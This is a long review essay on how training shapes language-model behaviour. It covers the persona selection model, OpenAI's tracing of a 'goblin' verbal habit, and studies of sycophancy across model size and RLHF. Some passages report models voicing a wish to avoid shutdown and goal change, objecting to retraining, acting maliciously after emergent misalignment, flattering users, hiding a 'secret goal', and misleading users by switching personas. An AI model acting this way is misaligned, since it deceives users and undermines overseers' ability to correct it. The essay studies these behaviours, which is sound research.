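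The ten models came from different companies, with different data and methods, so these peculiarities could come from the training regime or from the seed. If they come from the regime, a law about the training process could in principle cover them. Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether differences in word ratings predict differences in how the models behave in use.

Researchers who ignore differences between models can mistake one model's habits for traits of language models in general. *Beyond "AI Language"* (2026) warns that most studies of "AI language" rely almost entirely on ChatGPT. It cites an analysis of texts about diabetes in which ChatGPT and Gemini differed in style much as two human authors would.

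### How OpenAI traced a verbal habit

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an investigation of a few particular models. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked its verbal habits. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and of "gremlin" by 52%.

The habit became more obvious with GPT-5.4. OpenAI found that 66.7% of goblin mentions came from "Nerdy", an optional personality that accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses. Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses.

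Next, OpenAI compared responses from reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with responses to the same tasks that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for sounding nerdy tended to be higher for responses that mentioned the creatures. As the habit grew in responses with the Nerdy prompt, it grew by nearly the same proportion in responses without the prompt. Some of the model's own responses later went into fine-tuning data, which probably reinforced the habit. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex.

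This investigation began with a finished model and ended with a cause in training. It was still idiographic, because it explained how one line of models acquired one habit but didn't establish how much a reward for playfulness would increase any other habit. Whether a study looks for laws or explains a single case is therefore separate from whether it examines training or finished models. Researchers can look for laws by comparing many finished models, for example, and the history of one training run is still a single case.

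The case also shows why developers can't rely on knowledge of training alone. OpenAI designed the reward and had access to all the data, but it learned of the problem from the model's users.

### The Assistant as a character

Another argument for studying finished models starts from the characters they play. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) set out a view that several earlier writers had developed. All three work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

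To predict the next line of a story, a base model has to keep track of what the characters believe and want. Pretraining therefore teaches the network to simulate many personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Developers turn the network into a chatbot by giving it a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant" and having it write the Assistant's lines. Post-training then refines the network's representation of the Assistant. Marks and colleagues distinguish this character from the network that writes its lines, much as readers distinguish Hamlet from Shakespeare.

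They describe post-training as a process of weighing evidence. Each training example is a prompt with a response, and it favors the personas most likely to have given that response:

P(persona | example) ∝ P(response | prompt, persona) × P(persona)

Researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it began to answer other questions as if it were the 19th century. For example, it answered that the United States had 38 states.

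To illustrate how this could happen with invented numbers, suppose the network initially gives a 0.1% probability to the Assistant being a 19th-century writer and 99.9% to its being a modern one. If the older writer would use an archaic name half the time and the modern one 1% of the time, each example with an archaic name multiplies the odds of the older writer by 50. The probability of the 19th-century writer rises to 5% after one example, 71% after two and 99% after three. Marks and colleagues don't think training follows this calculation exactly, and they think the evidence doesn't support a literal version of the idea.

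In their view, post-training leaves a range of possible Assistants rather than one consistent character, and the conversation narrows that range further. Post-training can also teach the network new skills, such as formatting calls to a software tool, which the network then represents as the Assistant's.

### Evidence from behavior

Some of the behavioral evidence is that models show human traits their developers had no apparent reason to train. When a user asked why people crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another Claude model, running a vending machine business, told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing "a navy blue blazer with a red tie".

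In another test, the researchers wrote the start of a private thought in which Claude Opus 4 worried about revealing its secret goal. The model completed the thought with "making paperclips", a stock example from discussions of AI takeover. Marks and colleagues think it very unlikely that post-training rewarded this goal. They think the network produced a goal that an AI character with a secret would typically have.

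One reader of the post objected that the theory could have explained the opposite result equally well in many of the post's examples. The reader's main example was emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow fault, such as insecure code, makes a model malicious in unrelated conversations. The reader argued that most people who write insecure code are careless, not malicious, so the theory could also have explained a model that stayed friendly. Marks replied that the training examples looked much worse than ordinary carelessness, and that the theory predicts only that the trained model will be more malicious than the original. The reader conceded that the bird names were harder to explain away.

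The theory's treatment of behavior that isn't humanlike raises a similar problem. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 said it was incorrect and then said it was correct. Marks and colleagues suggest that the network was trying to portray a plausible Assistant and did it badly. If humanlike behavior supports the theory and other behavior only shows the limits of the network's skill, it is hard to say what would refute the theory. Predictions made before an experiment would be better evidence than explanations of known results.

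### Evidence from inside the network

Researchers can also look for personas in a network's internal activity. One common tool, the sparse autoencoder, breaks this activity into features, ideally one for each concept. Marks and colleagues cite a study that found a feature for sycophancy, which was active when the network read text in which people flattered each other. When the study's researchers strengthened this feature, the Assistant became more flattering.

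Another study found a direction in the network's activity that separates the Assistant from less Assistant-like characters. The same direction appeared in the base models, where it seemed to represent helpful, professional people. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that researchers could detect emotional content as accurately in base models' internal activity as in assistants'.

Marks and colleagues warn that these tools may make the evidence look too favorable, because features carried over from pretraining could be easier to interpret than those that post-training creates. Biderman and colleagues cite work in which sparse autoencoders gave plausible interpretations of networks with random weights, and note that two autoencoders with different seeds can find different features in the same network. These doubts apply less to the sycophancy experiment, because strengthening the feature changed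 what the Assistant wrote.

### How much the character explains

Even if the Assistant is a character, the network that generates its text might have aims of its own. Marks and colleagues describe a range of possible answers to whether it does, and leave the question open.

One extreme view is that the network is like an operating system running a simulation. It has no goals of its own, so all goal-directed behavior comes from the Assistant or another simulated character. The opposite view is that the network is a "shoggoth", an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask and could take it off. If the first view is right, a developer can make an assistant safe by ensuring the character has safe intentions, but if the second is right, even complete knowledge of the character would not be enough to ensure safety.

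An intermediate possibility is that a simple mechanism chooses which character speaks. Suppose a network can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. A developer trains it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The network could learn to portray Alice as a liar, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the system misleads its users even though neither character lies, so someone who studied the characters for dishonesty would find none.

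One experiment tested whether the Assistant's preferences affect text that the Assistant isn't supposed to be writing. The researchers wrote a message in which a user tosses a coin to decide whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 will get a probability problem about dice (heads) or a request for a program for poisoning a city's water supply (tails). The message broke off just before the result. The network continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, including some that swapped the sides of the coin, it consistently favored the result that led to the task Claude prefers, while the base model usually gave the two results about equal probability.

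This is evidence against the strictest view, that the network still only predicts text. It doesn't show that the network has goals, because post-training may have spread the Assistant's preferences to everything the network writes.

The answer could also change as developers do more reinforcement learning. Networks that started from random weights have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without any human examples, so training can produce goal-directed behavior without a persona. Marks and colleagues think the theory could become less useful, though they had not noticed this happening during 2025, when developers greatly expanded post-training.

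### Whether the persona view is a theory of training

The persona selection model explains a finished assistant by its character, but it also says what each stage of training contributes. Pretraining supplies the possible characters, and post-training selects and refines one. In the notation B = f(R, s, x), it proposes a particular form for f:

B = Σ P(behavior | persona, x) × P(persona | R, s, x)

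The sum runs over all the personas, and training affects behavior by changing their probabilities. So the theory is, in form, a process-level theory and not a rival to one. Marks and colleagues want theories that predict how behavior will change when developers train models differently, and they offer this as one.

Researchers have begun to test the persona selection model as a claim about training. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) examines how much of an assistant's behavior someone could understand by studying its base model. If the persona selection model is right, they should be able to understand a lot of it, and on the strongest reading of the claim, all of it.

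In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues looked for directions in the activity of the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 that correspond to traits such as malice and sycophancy. Directions extracted after just 0.22% of pretraining could still push the finished assistant toward a trait when the researchers activated them. This fits the claim that post-training works with characters that already exist, but it doesn't show that post-training used these directions to form the Assistant.

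The persona view competes with explanations based on reward. If training simply strengthens whatever earned reward, the same responses with the same rewards should have much the same effect. On the persona view, the effect depends on what a response implies about the character who gave it. Inoculation prompting seems to support the persona view. When developers change the training prompts to explicitly request an unwanted behavior, the behavior spreads less to other situations.

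The theory is not quantitative. Blank and colleagues found that one set of preference pairs lowered Tülu 3's sycophancy and another raised it. To predict this, someone would have had to judge in advance what kind of character each set suggested and how strongly, and the theory offers no procedure for doing so.

But it has a practical advantage over other theories of training, because people can use it without knowing how a developer trained a model. For example, Marks and colleagues predict from Claude's reluctance to answer harmful requests that it would also object to being retrained to answer them.

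### When a mechanism carries over to other models

Researchers who study a network's mechanisms usually hope their findings will apply to other networks. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks what would justify generalizing in this way. Much of the work concerns attention heads, components that let a network draw on earlier tokens as it processes the current one. The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect head 1 in layer 3 to do the same job in two different models.

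Trott proposes five axes along which a finding could carry over.

| Axis | What the models have in common | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | A component does the same job | Models of various sizes contain induction heads, which continue repeated patterns |
| Positional | It sits in a similar place | Heads with a certain job are always about halfway through the layers |
| Developmental | It forms at a similar point in training | Several specialized circuits begin to form after 2 to 10 billion tokens |
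| Relational | It works with the same kinds of components | Induction heads rely on heads that attend to the previous token |
| Configurational | It corresponds to a similar region or shape in the space of weights or activity | Heads with a certain job always occupy the same region of weight space |

The positional and configurational examples are hypothetical. Induction heads match across models on the first four axes, since they also tend to occupy similar relative positions. Trott considers only the functional axis essential to calling two mechanisms the same, but agreement on the others makes the claim more convincing. A finding may carry over on one axis but not another. In Trott's experiment, heads that attend to the previous token formed at similar times in different models but in different places.

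Studying finished models can produce general knowledge without a theory of training. If every capable language model contains a certain mechanism, researchers can describe what it does and use that description to predict behavior, however the models were trained. Induction heads are a promising candidate because repeated patterns help any model predict text.

For most mechanisms, however, researchers have to predict which models will share them. Trott's candidate predictors are the architecture, the training data and the initial weights, which are all features of training. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) give a reason to take these predictors seriously. They studied models that had been deliberately trained to misbehave so that researchers could test interpretability tools on them, and found that the test results depended strongly on the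 training method. A tool that finds a hidden behavior in one such model may therefore fail on another that acquired the behavior differently.

A critic could reply that mechanisms don't need to carry over between models if automated tools can analyze each new model from scratch. Trott answers that people would still need a theory to make sense of the similarities and differences the tools found. If mechanisms didn't carry over and no such tools existed, researchers would have to concentrate on a few important models and "hope they stop changing every year", as Chris Olah and several coauthors wrote in 2020.

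### Points in dispute

These views overlap with theories of training more than the usual contrast suggests. OpenAI traced its models' talk of goblins to a reward used in training, each stage of training has a role in the persona selection model, and Trott expects progress from connecting a model's design to its mechanisms. The two sides still disagree about how much a theory of training can achieve. The table shows the stronger form of each position.

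| Point in dispute | For laws of training | For studying finished models |
|---|---|---|
| Does behavior vary regularly with training? | Dispositions follow model size, data and post-training closely enough to fit a formula | Seeds and small details of the recipe matter too much for a formula to be useful |
| Does a model's history add information? | Checkpoints can reveal causes that the final weights hide | The final weights fix how a model responds, so tests and interventions on them are enough |
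| Why do models resemble each other? | Their developers use similar data, objectives and methods | They play similar characters or need the same mechanisms, even when their training differs |
| What outlasts a model version? | The relation between training and behavior | A character that the developer preserves, or a mechanism that every version contains |
| What does knowledge of training let someone predict? | The behavior of models that nobody has trained yet | Little that tests of the finished model wouldn't show more reliably |

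## Does behavior change regularly with model size and RLHF?

*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez, Ringer and colleagues, 2022) was the first broad attempt to measure how models' dispositions vary with training. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, measured how models' answers changed with size and amount of RLHF. Other researchers still cite the best-known result, that larger models are more sycophantic. But several tests of newer models show the opposite, and a theory of how training shapes behavior would have to explain both results.

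### Tests written by a language model

Writing tests of dispositions by hand is slow, so Perez and colleagues had a language model write 154 sets of questions. To test for a personality trait, for example, they asked the model for statements that a person with that trait would or wouldn't make, then used another model to filter out the ones that didn't fit. More complicated tests took several rounds of writing and filtering. Paid reviewers judged the questions relevant and agreed with 90% to 100% of the labels marking which answer showed the trait.

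The tests covered models with 810 million to 52 billion weights and up to 1,000 steps of RLHF. In the sycophancy tests, an invented user describes their background and asks for the model's opinion on politics, philosophy or language research. Larger models sided with the user more often, and the largest did so on over 90% of the questions about philosophy and language research. Larger models also more often expressed a wish to acquire resources and to keep their goals from changing. Before any RLHF, models with 22 or 52 billion weights chose the self-preserving answer about 60% of the time, while smaller ones stayed near 50%.

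Inverse scaling is when a measured behavior gets worse as models grow. Perez and colleagues also found some of the first cases in which more RLHF made behavior worse. The additional training led models to express stronger views on gun rights and immigration, and a stronger desire to avoid shutdown. Sycophancy, however, changed by less than 5 percentage points over 1,000 RLHF steps.

All of these results are answers to written questions, and picking the self-preserving option is different from resisting a shutdown. The models also came from a single company. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 rerun of the language-research questions on OpenAI's base models, which were at most very slightly sycophantic at any size. Perez and colleagues had suggested that base models agree with users because the internet contains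 many conversations between like-minded people. That can't be the whole explanation, since OpenAI's models also learned from internet text.

### How one sentence reversed a trend

*The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Ganguli, Askell and colleagues, 2023) tested a similar series of Anthropic models for social bias. The models had 810 million to 175 billion weights and 50 to 1,000 steps of RLHF. One question describes a grandfather and grandson trying to book a cab by phone and asks which of them was uncomfortable with the phone. Nothing in the description settles this, so the right answer is that it can't be determined, but a model that relies on stereotypes will pick the grandfather.

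Ganguli and colleagues found that larger models relied more on stereotypes. When the researchers added a sentence asking for an unbiased answer, the trend reversed. In the largest model, combining this request with a prompt to think first about how to avoid stereotypes cut the bias score by 84%. More RLHF lowered the score with or without the request. The researchers suggest that the training text contains many examples of prejudice and also of people recognizing and correcting it, and that a large model can learn both.

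In another test, researchers asked models whether to admit a student to a law course, changing only the student's race. The largest model favored white students by 3% without further instructions, but favored Black students by 7% when told to disregard race and reason first. When only told to disregard race, it treated the two groups equally after about 600 steps of RLHF, and further training made it favor Black students, so a steady trend can overshoot the desired behavior.

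In the notation B = f(R, s, x), these results show that the effect of size s depends on the prompt x. In the same models, bias increases with size under some prompts and decreases under others, so a law relating bias to size would also have to specify the prompt.

Ganguli and colleagues also reported that the ability to reduce bias on request appears at a threshold of 22 billion weights. *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024) disputes this. *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) concludes that the ability is not inherent in language models, because they are not morally sensitive and don't use outside feedback effectively when correcting themselves. The threshold may be specific to one series of models and one set of tests.

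### The same trend in Google's models

Sycophancy did increase with size in a second company's models. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, gave the three sycophancy tests from 2022 to Google's PaLM base models. Sycophancy rose by 19.8% between the models with 8 and 62 billion weights, and by another 10.0% between 62 and 540 billion. The second increase was about half as large, although each step multiplied the size by about eight or nine. Fine-tuning the smallest model to follow instructions raised its sycophancy by 26.0%, more than either increase in size did.

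The fine-tuned models also agreed with plainly false sums. All but the smallest rejected the claim that 1 + 1 = 956446 nearly every time when simply asked about it, but they tended to agree if the user claimed to be a mathematics professor who believed it.

Two footnotes in the paper limit what the size trend can show. One suggests that larger models may simply be better at identifying which answer matches the user's opinion. When users describe only their background, a model must infer what they probably think before it can side with them. A small model that can't do this will score near chance even if it is disposed to agree with users, so the test partly measures capability. The other footnote reports that ChatGPT and Google's Bard were not significantly sycophantic in preliminary experiments, possibly because of extra fine-tuning data or hidden instructions. So even in 2023, the trend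 did not extend to every assistant in public use.

Wei and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on artificial examples in which the truth of a claim was unrelated to the user's opinion. This reduced agreement on the opinion questions by 4.7% to 10.0%. On the false sums, the larger models now gave the right answer almost every time, but the smallest began to agree with every false claim. The researchers suspect it was too small to judge whether the claims were true.

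### Newer models that hold out longer

By 2025 the trend with size seemed to have reversed. In *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*, Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models in five-turn conversations. In the debate test, they told the model to defend an assigned position. The user then disagreed four times in identical words, without offering an argument.

| Model | Base model keeps its position after one objection | Assistant keeps its position after one objection | Turns the assistant holds out, of 5 |
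|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 71% | 15% | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 100% | 98% | 3.65 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 89% | 100% | 4.90 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 94% | 45% | 2.44 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 100% | 99% | 4.85 |

Hong and colleagues conclude that post-training amplifies sycophancy and that size reduces it. The table supports a narrower claim about post-training, that it made the small models much more likely to give way but had little effect on the large ones. In a second test, where the user tried to justify a stereotype, the Qwen and Llama assistants gave way sooner than their base models at every size. Size also helped less in this test, and the average number of turns before the Qwen assistants gave way rose only from 0.72 to 1.32.

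Training for step-by-step reasoning also helped. In the stereotype test, DeepSeek-R1 held out for 2.72 turns and DeepSeek-V3 for 1.99. The two models have the same number of weights, so size alone can't explain the difference.

In the debate test, the researchers told each model to defend its position, so a model that is better at following instructions will seem less sycophantic. The opinion tests have the opposite flaw. Greater ability can therefore raise measured sycophancy in the opinion tests and lower it in the debate test, even if the underlying disposition stays the same.

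### How firmly a model holds its answer

A more precise measurement separates two quantities that determine whether a model abandons a correct answer. De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, define a model's margin as

margin = log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

A user's claim that the wrong answer is right shifts this margin by an amount we call the push. The model switches to the wrong answer if the push is larger than the margin it started with.

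Suppose a claim lowers a model's margin for the correct one of two answers by 3. A model that initially gives that answer a probability of 90% starts with a margin of 2.2, ends at −0.8 and switches. A model that starts at 99% has a margin of 4.6, ends at 1.6 and keeps its answer. The second model does better if we count switched answers, even though the claim influenced both models equally.

De Marez and colleagues tested 56 open-weight models with 0.3 to 32 billion weights, using questions the models could answer correctly without pressure. Larger assistants switched answers less often under pressure. Among base models, the switching rate showed no clear trend with size, because larger models had wider margins but were also slightly more sensitive to pressure. Post-training made models more robust in 17 of 23 matched pairs, and five of the six exceptions had 4 billion weights or fewer. Most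 of the benefit came from wider margins. After adjusting for the larger scale of the assistants' margins, the researchers could not detect an overall difference in sensitivity between assistants and base models.

The statistical model explained only about 59% of the variation between language models. Size and its interaction with post-training accounted for about 63% of that explained variation, or a little over a third of the total. That is substantial for a single variable, but it leaves most of the differences to other causes.

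Yao and colleagues made a similar separation and found that the influence of a user's claim did not shrink with size. The sentence "I think the answer is" followed by a wrong option pushed Qwen2.5 base models by 1.4 to 2.8 at every size from 7 to 72 billion weights. Among the assistants, the largest pushes were at 32 and 72 billion. The base models became only a little firmer over this range. De Marez and colleagues saw a clearer gain in firmness, perhaps because their range began with much smaller models.

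Size did affect whose claim mattered most. The smallest Qwen base model gave slightly more weight to the user's claim than to a professor's, while the largest gave slightly more to the professor's. The shift was bigger in the assistant models.

Some of the shift in models' answers may come from the mention of an answer rather than from deference. In Yao and colleagues' tests, merely mentioning that a certain letter was among the options had at least half the effect of saying that a professor had chosen it. De Marez and colleagues included comparison prompts with social pressure but no named answer, and these almost never changed a model's choice. That result rules out social framing alone as the cause, but it doesn't separate the effect of endorsing an answer from the effect of naming it.

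### Whether the trend really reversed

Much of the apparent reversal comes from a change in what was measured. Yao and colleagues point out that the 2022 and PaLM studies measured agreement with a view stated in the prompt, while Hong and colleagues measured whether a model gives way in conversation. These behaviors appear at different stages of training, so they need not change with size in the same way. Canale's 2026 study of scaling laws for alignment used the original kind of test and still found the original trend, with larger Qwen2.5 base models siding with users more often.

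But the measure can't explain every difference. Anthropic's and OpenAI's base models gave different results on the same questions, which suggests that something about how they were trained mattered. In the conversation test, V3 and R1 are the same size but were trained differently. Newer models are also more capable at a given size, which affects the two kinds of test in opposite directions.

To work out how much each cause contributes, researchers would have to give both kinds of test to one series of models and repeat the comparison with several post-training recipes. Until someone does, the evidence doesn't support a general law that sycophancy grows or shrinks with model size.

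### How RLHF can amplify agreement

The effect of RLHF is easier to derive than the effect of size. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when optimizing a reward makes an existing tendency stronger. RLHF typically seeks high reward while keeping the model close to its starting point. For each prompt x, it looks for the response probabilities π that maximize

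average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_base)

Here π_base gives the probabilities before RLHF, and KL measures how far π has moved from them. The constant β sets the price of moving, so a small β means strong optimization. (Shapira and colleagues use the symbol for the inverse of this quantity.)

At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one response to another can't bring any gain. This requires r − β · log(π/π_base) to have the same value for every response, where r is the response's reward. Solving for π gives

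π(y | x) = π_base(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The new probability of each response y is proportional to its original probability times a factor that grows with its reward.

Now suppose the model can only agree or disagree with a user's false belief. It agrees with probability 0.4 before RLHF, and agreeing earns one more unit of reward. With β = 1, the odds of agreeing are

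(0.4/0.6) · e¹ ≈ 1.81

which is a probability of about 0.64. With β = 0.5, the factor is e² instead, and the probability rises to about 0.83. In log-odds, the rule is simply

log-odds after RLHF = log-odds before + (reward gap)/β

The reward gap is the reward for agreeing minus the reward for disagreeing. If the gap is negative, the same procedure makes the model less sycophantic.

Real models can agree or disagree in many ways, each with its own reward. In general, RLHF increases agreement on a prompt exactly when the average of exp(r/β) is higher among the base model's agreeing responses than among its disagreeing ones. Write m₁ and m₀ for these two averages and p for the original probability of agreeing. The change is then

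p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z

Because of the factor p(1 − p), a tendency the base model hardly has will grow little. In the two-response example with β = 1, a model that starts at 1% ends at only 2.7%.

Comparing the average rewards of agreeing and disagreeing responses is enough to predict whether weak optimization will raise or lower the agreement rate, but it can mislead when optimization is strong. Suppose every disagreeing response gets a reward of 1, while agreeing responses get 0 nine times out of ten and 4 the rest of the time, for an average of 0.4. Starting from 40% agreement, weak RLHF (β = 10) lowers the rate to about 39%, but strong RLHF (β = 1) raises it to about 61% because it makes the rare high-reward agreeing responses much more likely. A trend fitted to light training could therefore have the wrong sign for heavier training.

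The derivation applies to any behavior, including the strong political views and the stated desire to avoid shutdown that Perez and colleagues saw increase with RLHF. But it describes the ideal end point, which training algorithms only approximate. The 2022 study varied the number of RLHF steps, which is not the same as β. More steps bring a model closer to whatever behavior is rewarded, so predicting their effect requires knowing the reward.

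### Different kinds of sycophancy in one training run

Human preferences are one source of a reward gap. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) analyzed 15,000 pairs of responses that people had compared for Anthropic. Agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which response people preferred, although they also favored truthful responses.

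When a user stated a misconception, the reward model Anthropic used to train Claude 2 rated a persuasive sycophantic response above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that also explained the mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic response, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic response still scored higher 45% of the time. Which response earns more reward therefore depends on how well the model can write a correction. If larger models explain mistakes better, the same reward model could make a small model more sycophantic and a large one less so. That would fit the results in which post-training harmed mainly small models, but no experiment here tests this explanation directly.

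Different forms of sycophancy also responded differently to optimization. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model increasingly adjusted its feedback to whether the user liked a text, and more often repeated a user's mistake about who had written a poem. Sharma and colleagues then used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 responses from a version of the older Claude 1.3. Stronger selection made the mistakes about poems less common and reduced the influence of users' guesses on the model's answers to factual questions.

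The two experiments used different starting models, prompts and methods of optimization, so they don't show which of these was responsible. Knowing only that a model was optimized more against this reward model is not enough to predict even the direction of the change. Claude 2 already showed sycophancy before its reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed to it.

### Size as a variable in a law

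An earlier section used the simple formula

log-odds of p = c₀ + c₁ · log₁₀ N + c₂ · T

in which N is the size and T the amount of post-training. For sycophancy, neither c₁ nor c₂ is a constant. The sign of c₁ depends on the test and the training recipe, and the sign of c₂ depends on the reward and sometimes on N. The formula can still be useful within one series of models that share a recipe and take the same test, which is how developers would normally use it.

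Size alone is therefore the wrong variable for a general law of sycophancy. It works in the law for the loss because there it measures something that directly limits how well a network can predict text. A better law for sycophancy would use quantities closer to the behavior, such as how often the base model agrees, how firmly it holds its answers, and how the reward model scores the responses the language model actually writes. Size would matter through its effects on these quantities.

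A developer can measure all three before starting RLHF by sampling responses from the base model and scoring them. Shapira and colleagues did this for several models and datasets and found that the reward gap predicted whether sycophancy would rise or fall. Predicting the direction of change is less than scaling laws achieve for the loss, but it is still a testable prediction about a disposition, made from the training setup.

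## When in training do behavioral traits appear?

RLHF has little effect on a tendency that the base model hardly has, so it matters which tendencies a model acquires before post-training. To find out, researchers need checkpoints saved throughout training. They also need several runs that differ only in random seed, to separate regularities from chance. No public suite of models offers both for a modern assistant, so the evidence comes from several suites with different strengths.

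### The open suites

| Suite | Models | Checkpoints per run | What varies while the rest stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiBERTs | 25 runs of one small model | 28, for five of the runs | Seed |
| Pythia | 8 sizes, 70 million to 12 billion weights | 154 | Size, or the amount of repeated text |
| PolyPythias | 5 sizes, 14 to 410 million weights, with 10 seeds each | 154 | Seed |
| OLMo 2 | 1 to 32 billion weights | Many, from every stage | Stage of training |
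| Olmo 3 | 7 and 32 billion weights | Many, from every stage | Stage of training, or type of post-training |

Every Pythia run lasted 143,000 steps of about 2.1 million tokens each. *Pythia* reports that the researchers saved each model before training, at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then at every thousandth step. The close spacing at the start is useful because a lot happens before step 2,000, in the first 1.4% of training. All eight model sizes received the same texts in the same order, and a published tool reconstructs the exact contents of every batch. The researchers also trained a second set of models on a version of the data with near-duplicates removed.

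*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine seeds at each of five small model sizes. Each seed changes both the starting weights and how the texts are shuffled into batches, so a difference between two runs could come from either. Sellam and colleagues had earlier released a set of repeated runs, the MultiBERTs, but their first checkpoint is at step 20,000, too late to show how training begins.

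The Ai2 models are larger, and they include checkpoints from mid-training and post-training, which the other suites lack. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) introduced versions of OLMo 2 with 7, 13 and 32 billion weights. Both OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 lack very early checkpoints. The first one available for the 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 comes after 1 billion tokens, according to *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026). Neither suite repeats all of training with different seeds.

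### From single words to longer patterns

The clearest regularities concern word prediction. Before neural networks took over, engineers often predicted words with n-gram models, which only count:

P(word | previous n − 1 words) = count(previous words, then the word) / count(previous words)

If "olive" appears 1,000 times in a collection of text and "oil" follows it 600 times, a bigram model (n = 2) gives "oil" a probability of 60% after "olive". A unigram model (n = 1) gives each word a probability equal to its overall frequency, regardless of context. A 5-gram model uses the previous four words.

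*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) compared the predictions of 1,418 checkpoints with n-gram counts from the models' own training data. The test covered over 110,000 words in sentences that did not appear in that data. During training, the models' predictions came closest to the unigram model first, then to the bigram model, and so on up to 5-grams. As the match with longer n-grams improved, the match with shorter ones declined, especially in larger models.

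This order held for Pythia models of every size and for models trained on a different collection of text. It also held for Mamba and RWKV, two architectures that are not transformers, the type of network behind most language models. To compare architectures, the researchers trained 18 models, with six seeds for each of three architectures, on the same text at the same steps. From step 80 onward, the models' predictions had a correlation of at least 0.93 with one another, even across architectures.

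Michaelov and colleagues also found that a word's frequency, its n-gram probability, and the similarity of its meaning to that of the preceding words explained up to 98% of the variation in the probabilities the models gave to words. The figure is high partly because n-gram counts describe how people write, so the predictions of any model that predicts text well will largely match them. The figure also covers ordinary words in ordinary sentences. Whether a model answers "yes" or "no" after a user's objection would hardly affect it, but could decide the result of a sycophancy test.

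Language models seem to learn grammar before meaning. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared the probabilities that Pythia models gave to correct and incorrect word forms, such as "books" and "book" after "I love". The models began to give correct forms higher probability by about 100 million training tokens, and this tendency leveled off between 1 and 10 billion. Their internal representations of words began to approach their final state only after 1 billion tokens and settled after 100 billion.

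Olmo 3 went through these changes in the same order but much later. Its word representations settled at about 2 trillion tokens, 20 times as many as for Pythia, but both models were about a third of the way through pretraining at that point. This match may be partly due to the measure, which compares each checkpoint with the final one, so similarity has to reach its maximum at the end of training, however long training takes. A law about when something appears would therefore have to be stated in terms of either tokens or the share of training completed.

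### Agreement between seeds over time

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, calculated the KL divergence between the predictions of models trained with five seeds at each of the five PolyPythias sizes. They found a more complicated pattern than the steady convergence that would occur if training determined behavior completely.

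| Steps | Models with different seeds | What the models are learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Barely change | Almost nothing, so all words remain about equally likely |
| 16 to 256 | Quickly become more alike | How common each word is |
| 256 to 2,000 | Quickly become less alike | How to use context |
| After 2,000 | Slowly become more alike again | How to make better use of earlier text, as induction heads form |

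The loss fell throughout, so between steps 256 and 2,000 the models became less similar while improving at the same task. There are apparently many ways to begin using context, and the seed influences which one a model learns. Larger models became similar again faster. The smallest models ended training about as different from one another as they had been at the start.

The averages hide large differences between words. By the end of training, the models agreed well on frequent words and on function words such as "the" and "of". They agreed less on content words such as nouns, verbs and adjectives, and they differed more on rare words than they had before training. This makes it harder to extend the result to dispositions, because an assistant's opinions and advice depend heavily on content words.

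Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between models trained with different random seeds on multiple-choice questions. They used Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for identical answers. On two science tests, agreement peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. The researchers suspect the early peak arose because all the models chose the same wrong answers.

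Accuracy, by contrast, was generally consistent across seeds, with only two outliers among the 50 runs. Van der Wal and colleagues found that these two had begun to develop differently long before their scores dropped. Two ordinary runs can therefore reach similar scores while disagreeing on many individual questions. In such a case, a law could predict how often a model does something even if nobody could predict its answer to a particular prompt.

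### Attention to the previous word

Internal mechanisms also appear on a regular schedule. Trott studied attention heads that focus on the preceding token, which induction heads rely on. Each head was scored by the average share of its attention that goes from a token to the one just before it:

score = average of A(i, i − 1) over all tokens after the first

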